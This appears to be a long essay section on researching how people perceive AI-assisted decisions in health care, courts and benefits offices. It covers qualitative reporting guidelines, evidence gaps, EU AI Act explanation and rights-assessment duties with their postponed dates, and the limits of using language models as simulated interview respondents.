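Reporting checklists help readers see what researchers did. The best known, COREQ, dates from 2007 and has 32 items on interviews and focus groups. According to *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, it has more than 35,000 citations, though researchers still dispute how well it suits qualitative work. Braun and Clarke object that COREQ treats the researcher's influence both as a bias to remove and as an unavoidable part of the work. They have published their own guidelines, RTARG, for reflexive analysis. In the skin-lesion study, COREQ would suit the codebook analysis and RTARG the reflexive one. Following either does not make a poor study good, since researchers can accurately report that they asked a leading question.

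Researchers now use language models to write interview questions and to transcribe and translate recordings, which gives them new things to report. These uses are different from having a model simulate the participants. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans for a version of COREQ that covers them. If a transcription program dropped "Maybe he did" from the invented excerpt, the transcript would lose the first sign that the patient doubted the check.

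Reviewers who combine qualitative studies can use a method called GRADE-CERQual to grade their confidence in each finding from high to very low. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* defines confidence as how far a finding is "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest". Hou and colleagues used the method to grade findings about patients' worries about AI. They judged the methodological weaknesses to be minor for all six themes, although few of the studies clearly discussed the researchers' own influence.

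An interviewer's ties to the people who built an AI system can affect some findings more than others. Patients would probably mention privacy to almost any interviewer, but they may be polite about the system when the interviewer works with its developers. Reviewers should therefore lower their confidence more in a finding that patients trust AI because they trust the staff than in a finding about privacy.

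Syntheses also miss studies that researchers never publish. *What happens to qualitative studies initially presented as conference abstracts*, a survey of researchers, found that a considerable share of qualitative health studies were still unpublished six to eight years after a conference presentation. The researchers surveyed mostly blamed a lack of time and resources, and rarely their findings. If they are right, the missing studies are not systematically skewed for or against AI, but reviewers still lose interviews that might have contained a rare view or a negative case.

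## The case for much more evaluation, and the objections to it

A study like the skin-lesion design would take more than half a year and describe 40 patients. Whether hospitals, courts and benefits offices should pay for many such studies depends on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Organisations make more and more decisions about people with the help of AI.
2. How fair people think a decision is affects whether they comply with it and whether they appeal.
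3. Existing research covers few people and few real decisions.
4. Organisations are therefore adopting these systems faster than anyone learns how people receive them, and researchers should do far more to find out.

The claim that AI use is widespread is the safest. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a 2020 report that examined AI use across 142 US federal departments, agencies and subagencies and found the same problems with documentation, explanation and oversight in many of them. But a count of systems overstates their influence if professionals ignore them, as Pennsylvania's judges ignored their risk tool.

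### Whether perceived unfairness changes what people do

Abiri argues that voluntary compliance depends on whether people recognise an authority as rightful, not only on how well it performs. The argument rests on Tom Tyler's research on human authorities, and Abiri does not test it on AI. The main example is social media platforms, which gave far more people a way to speak in public. Yet the public questioned the platforms' right to set the rules, and they faced "real prospects of audience withdrawal". This does not show that users actually left, however, and people can resent a platform for years while using it every day.

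Most evidence about AI decisions concerns people's attitudes. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues) found that people rate algorithmic personnel decisions as less just and less trustworthy, and think less well of the organisations that use them. In customer service, people's intentions were clearly less favourable towards automated agents than towards human staff, but their behaviour hardly differed. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) comes closer to measuring compliance. Its experiment tests how honest people are when a human or an algorithm checks their reports, though cheating an auditor is different from defying a decision.

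A rough calculation shows how hard the effect would be to see. In the larger robot court experiment, replacing a human judge with an algorithm lowered perceived fairness by about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose that a drop of one standard deviation in perceived fairness lowers people's tendency to comply by 0.3 standard deviations, a figure invented for illustration. Then:

effect on compliance = 0.33 × 0.3 ≈ 0.1 standard deviations

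If 20% of defendants normally miss a court date and the tendency to comply follows a bell curve, about 23% would now miss one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 3,100 defendants in each group, for a total more than three times the number of cases in the Dane County trial. Three extra missed dates per hundred would matter to a court, but nobody working there would notice them without a large study. The link between perception and compliance is therefore plausible but unproven, and the small studies that found no link are weak evidence against it.

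The link to appeals is even harder to predict. People who think a decision is unfair have a motive to challenge it, but they also need evidence, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* observes that organisations have little incentive to provide it.

Studying these judgements can show whether people accept a decision or feel helpless to contest it, which is a better reason to study them than their effect on compliance. Compliance is not always good for the person who complies, as when Dutch parents repaid childcare benefits they did not owe. An office that tracks only repayments and appeals cannot tell whether people felt acceptance or helplessness without asking them.

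### Whom researchers have asked

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* is the most thorough count of research on perceived fairness. Its published version covers 58 studies and finds that the evidence comes almost exclusively from Western democracies. Of the 39 studies in an earlier version, 23 used data collected in the United States, two each in Britain and the Netherlands, and one each in Germany, South Korea and China. Four used data from several countries, and five did not include this information.

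Researchers have recently begun to look elsewhere, but not always at comparable decisions. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed university students in Bangladesh about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. These scenarios are familiar to the students, which makes their answers more meaningful, but none resembles a diagnosis or a bail hearing.

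Qualitative research is not as rare as its advocates sometimes imply. Of the 39 studies, seven were qualitative and ten mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, so 17 included some qualitative work. The imbalance is in the number of people:

| Synthesis | Studies | Participants | Average per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues: patients' worries about AI in health care (qualitative) | 25 | 528 | 21 |
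| Moritz and colleagues: reactions to algorithms in personnel decisions (quantitative) | 53 | 24,578 | 464 |
| Qin and colleagues: preferences between AI and humans in 93 contexts (quantitative) | 163 | 82,078 | 504 |

The largest of these syntheses has about 155 times as many participants as the qualitative one. But an hour's interview yields far more about one person than a few ratings do, so the ratio doesn't measure how much we have learned from each literature. The populations also differ, since Hou and colleagues' participants were patients talking about health care, while the other two syntheses cover job applicants, consumers and people who were only imagining such roles.

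Tens of thousands of people have taken part in this research, so the claim that it covers "few people" is wrong as it stands. But very few of them were judging a decision about themselves. Field studies, for example, supplied only about one in twenty of the results in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) noted that researchers understood little about how direct experience of a decision affects people's ethical views. Interviews with patients have since narrowed that gap a little, but there are still no interviews with defendants about their own scores.

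The gap in evidence is wider for generative AI. The review of 58 studies and the review of 83 papers on trust that Biały and colleagues discuss both appeared before ChatGPT. Among later studies, the German tenancy survey described generative AI in an invented dispute, and the AI in the Philippine recruitment experiment made no hiring decisions. The older findings may not apply to language models, because a risk score comes without reasons, while a language model can write a persuasive justification that had no part in producing its recommendation. Studies of whether explanations make decisions seem fairer mostly assumed that the explanations described the system accurately.

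These gaps support more research with people who have been subject to real AI-assisted decisions, rather than more evaluation in general. A study of 40 people who had lost a benefit, a job or their liberty after such a decision would be among the first of its kind, while another vignette experiment with American online workers would add little to the hundreds that exist.

### What European law requires

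A legal duty to ask people about AI-assisted decisions would produce this research without academics having to find funding first. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes close to creating one. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits and the courts, and the Act places special obligations on organisations that use AI in these ways.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must name the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and the ways to complain, and then notify a supervisory authority of the results. A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants usually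 has no such duty.

The article does not require an organisation to speak to anyone in the groups it names. Only Recital 96, in the preamble, mentions consultation, and it suggests that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society groups. The closest thing to a duty is Article 35(9) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations that carry out a data protection assessment to seek the views of the people concerned, but only "where appropriate".

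The amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets organisations reuse parts of that data protection assessment in the rights assessment. Any views an organisation collected from people for the data protection assessment could then carry over, but it could also complete both assessments without talking to anyone affected.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, with one exception, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It still applies if a human signs off the decision, because the decision need only be based on the AI's output. However, most patients could not use Article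 86 to ask about a scan, because diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk as a medical device under Annex I, not under Annex III.

The dates have changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed much of the law. Together with the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it gives this schedule:

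| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| General application of the Act, including Article 86 on its face | August 2, 2026 |
| Obligations for Annex III uses, including rights impact assessments | December 2, 2027 |
| Obligations for AI in products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing the right to an explanation, and Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual that predates the Omnibus, also gives August 2, 2026 as the right's starting date. But it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk. The Omnibus also exempts operators of systems in use before the obligations begin, unless the design changes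 significantly. A welfare office that introduces a system in November 2027 might therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

Even when the right applies, it may not help people as much as campaigners hope. BEUC, a European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge wrong or unfair decisions without insight into how an organisation reached them. But according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one.

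There is also a technical difficulty, because an explanation can expose a model's error without giving someone strong grounds to contest a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and an explanation shows that asking for a larger sum would have raised the applicant's chances. This looks absurd, and the applicant may conclude that the model is broken. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* shows that the oddity proves only that the model is wrong about some similar case, which is a weak reason to reverse this refusal. The applicant would have a stronger case if they could show that the bank had recorded the wrong salary, that it had overlooked a fact that would have changed the result, or that other models, equally well supported by the data, would have approved the loan. An account of the "main elements" of the decision might reveal the wrong salary but probably not the disagreement between models.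 The paper argues that the GDPR already gives people some rights to this evidence.

Researchers could find out whether explanations help by interviewing people who ask for them. European institutions have so far paid more attention to those who develop, sell and use AI. For example, *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), draws on interviews with these groups.

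### Popularity is not justice

Some critics would object to so much interviewing because approval cannot make a decision just. Political scientists have found that people think it fair to give public goods to those who seem unlucky but not to those who seem lazy. A benefits algorithm that cut payments to claimants who seemed lazy could be popular and still deny people money they are legally entitled to. The public also seems content with a judge who barely looks at the AI's advice.

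Abiri avoids the objection by treating legitimacy as a belief, separate from how well a system performs. On this view, a researcher who reports that claimants accept an algorithm is not saying that the algorithm is just. That is correct, but it does not explain why an office should change anything because of what claimants think.

How much weight people's views deserve depends on what they are judging. Auditors should determine whether an algorithm penalises dual nationality. The Dutch parents could not see that the one used on them did, so their approval would have been no evidence that it didn't. The recipient of a letter is the best judge of whether she could understand the reasons it gave, and if she couldn't, the letter has failed even if a lawyer admires it. How much accuracy to give up for an explanation is a choice between values, in which experts have no special authority. Citizens'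 views should therefore count for a great deal, though not enough to let a majority vote away a minority's rights.

Public perception therefore deserves most weight on interactional fairness and on trade-offs between values, and least on hidden bias.

### Judgements based on mistakes

People may also be wrong about the systems they judge. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) suggests that the public and computer scientists may have different ideas about what causes algorithmic unfairness, but it calls for more research. If a patient rejects an AI because she wrongly thinks it sells her photographs, the hospital has a reason to correct her but not to change the AI.

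The hospital can know that only if it first asks what she believes. At the end of the interview, the interviewer can correct the mistake and ask whether she still objects. If she does, her objection did not depend on the mistake.

Misunderstanding how a decision was made can also lead people to judge it too favourably. A patient may be satisfied because he imagines a dermatologist studying his photograph for ten minutes, when the check took 20 seconds. Anyone who dismisses complaints because patients misunderstand the process should also dismiss satisfaction scores from patients who understand it no better. Organisations rarely do, which is a good reason to measure understanding among both satisfied patients and those who complain.

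### Research that helps to sell a system

Studies of acceptance can become market research. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, justify studying perceived fairness partly because it matters for the "broader acceptance" of algorithmic systems. That aim is legitimate, but a researcher who wants acceptance will look for the explanation or the friendly voice that raises ratings, and may never ask whether the organisation should use the system.

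Abiri describes something similar among technology companies. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about what users may post and publishes reasoned opinions, much like a court. Abiri grants that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they do not explain why a company should hold this power. A hospital could use an interview study in the same way, publishing sympathetic quotations from patients as proof that it listened without changing anything.

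The objection that evaluations can serve as publicity is harder to answer than the others. Better methods don't remove it, because a careful study helps to sell a system more than a sloppy one does. Independent funding and publishing the complaints in full both help, but the most useful safeguard is for the organisation to state beforehand which findings would make it change or withdraw the system. If a hospital cannot name any, patients would be right to suspect that their interviews are for publicity.

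### Views that go out of date

Average aversion to AI appears to have weakened since 2015, so a study that takes two years may describe attitudes that people no longer hold. This is a serious problem for estimates of how many people object to AI. It is probably less serious for findings about their reasons, though the evidence is thin. British participants in 2018 objected to being reduced to a percentage, and the most common reason Germans gave in 2021 was that each person is unique. The two groups answered different questions, so the similarity suggests but does not prove that people's reasons have stayed the same.

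Rapid change is also a reason to start sooner. Nobody can go back and record what claimants thought before an office introduced its system, and memories of earlier views are unreliable. Europe has delayed its requirement for organisations to carry out rights impact assessments until December 2027, so researchers could interview people before then and return afterwards to see whether anything changed for them.

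### Simulated respondents

If interviews are slow and expensive, a language model might answer in place of the patient. In 2023, a start-up called Synthetic Users offered research "without the users". Some academics have proposed "silicon samples", in which a model answers as people with given backgrounds would.

*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 19 qualitative researchers between March and June 2024. Each brought an anonymised transcript from a recent study, described one of their participants to a language model, and interviewed the model as if it were that person. The researchers were sceptical at first, and were surprised to hear stories like those their real participants had told. After several more questions, they noticed that the answers lacked concrete, lived detail and that it was unclear whose knowledge the answers represented.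 The researchers also worried that their own assumptions would influence the results more, that simulated people cannot consent or refuse, that communities' own perspectives would disappear, and that the practice would discredit qualitative research.

The test had weaknesses. The researchers knew they were talking to a machine, and because they interview people for a living, they had an interest in concluding that interviews can't be replaced. Models from early 2024 are also far behind today's, so the complaints about vague answers may be out of date.

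Kapania and colleagues summarise other studies that measured how accurately models reproduce people's answers. The accuracy of a model trained to fill in missing answers in opinion polls varied with people's socioeconomic status, politics and demographic identity. Another study found that models' answers resembled those of liberal, educated and affluent Americans more than those of people over 65, which matters for research on patients. A third found that models misrepresented some groups, such as people with impaired vision, and made members of a group sound too alike. More advanced models sometimes gave unnaturally precise answers, a problem called "hyper-accuracy distortion". A simulated patient who understands the skin-lesion system perfectly would be a poor guide to real patients, some of whom barely know that AI was involved.

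Better models may fix much of this, but they cannot establish what happened to real people. A model can generate a plausible account of a patient who phones her family doctor after a week of worry, but researchers would still have to interview patients at a particular hospital to learn whether they made that call. The difficulty is greatest where simulation would save the most effort. For example, there are hardly any real interviews with defendants judged with the help of a risk score, so researchers have little to check simulated interviews against.

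Simulation has more modest uses, such as letting researchers practise interviews, the subject of *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026). If a simulated participant's answer shows a misunderstanding of "Who is responsible?", the interviewer could learn that the question is ambiguous before a patient hears it. To test whether simulation can do more, researchers could give experienced analysts real and simulated transcripts, unlabelled, and compare the themes they find in each. The real transcripts would have to be new, because the model may have been trained on published ones.
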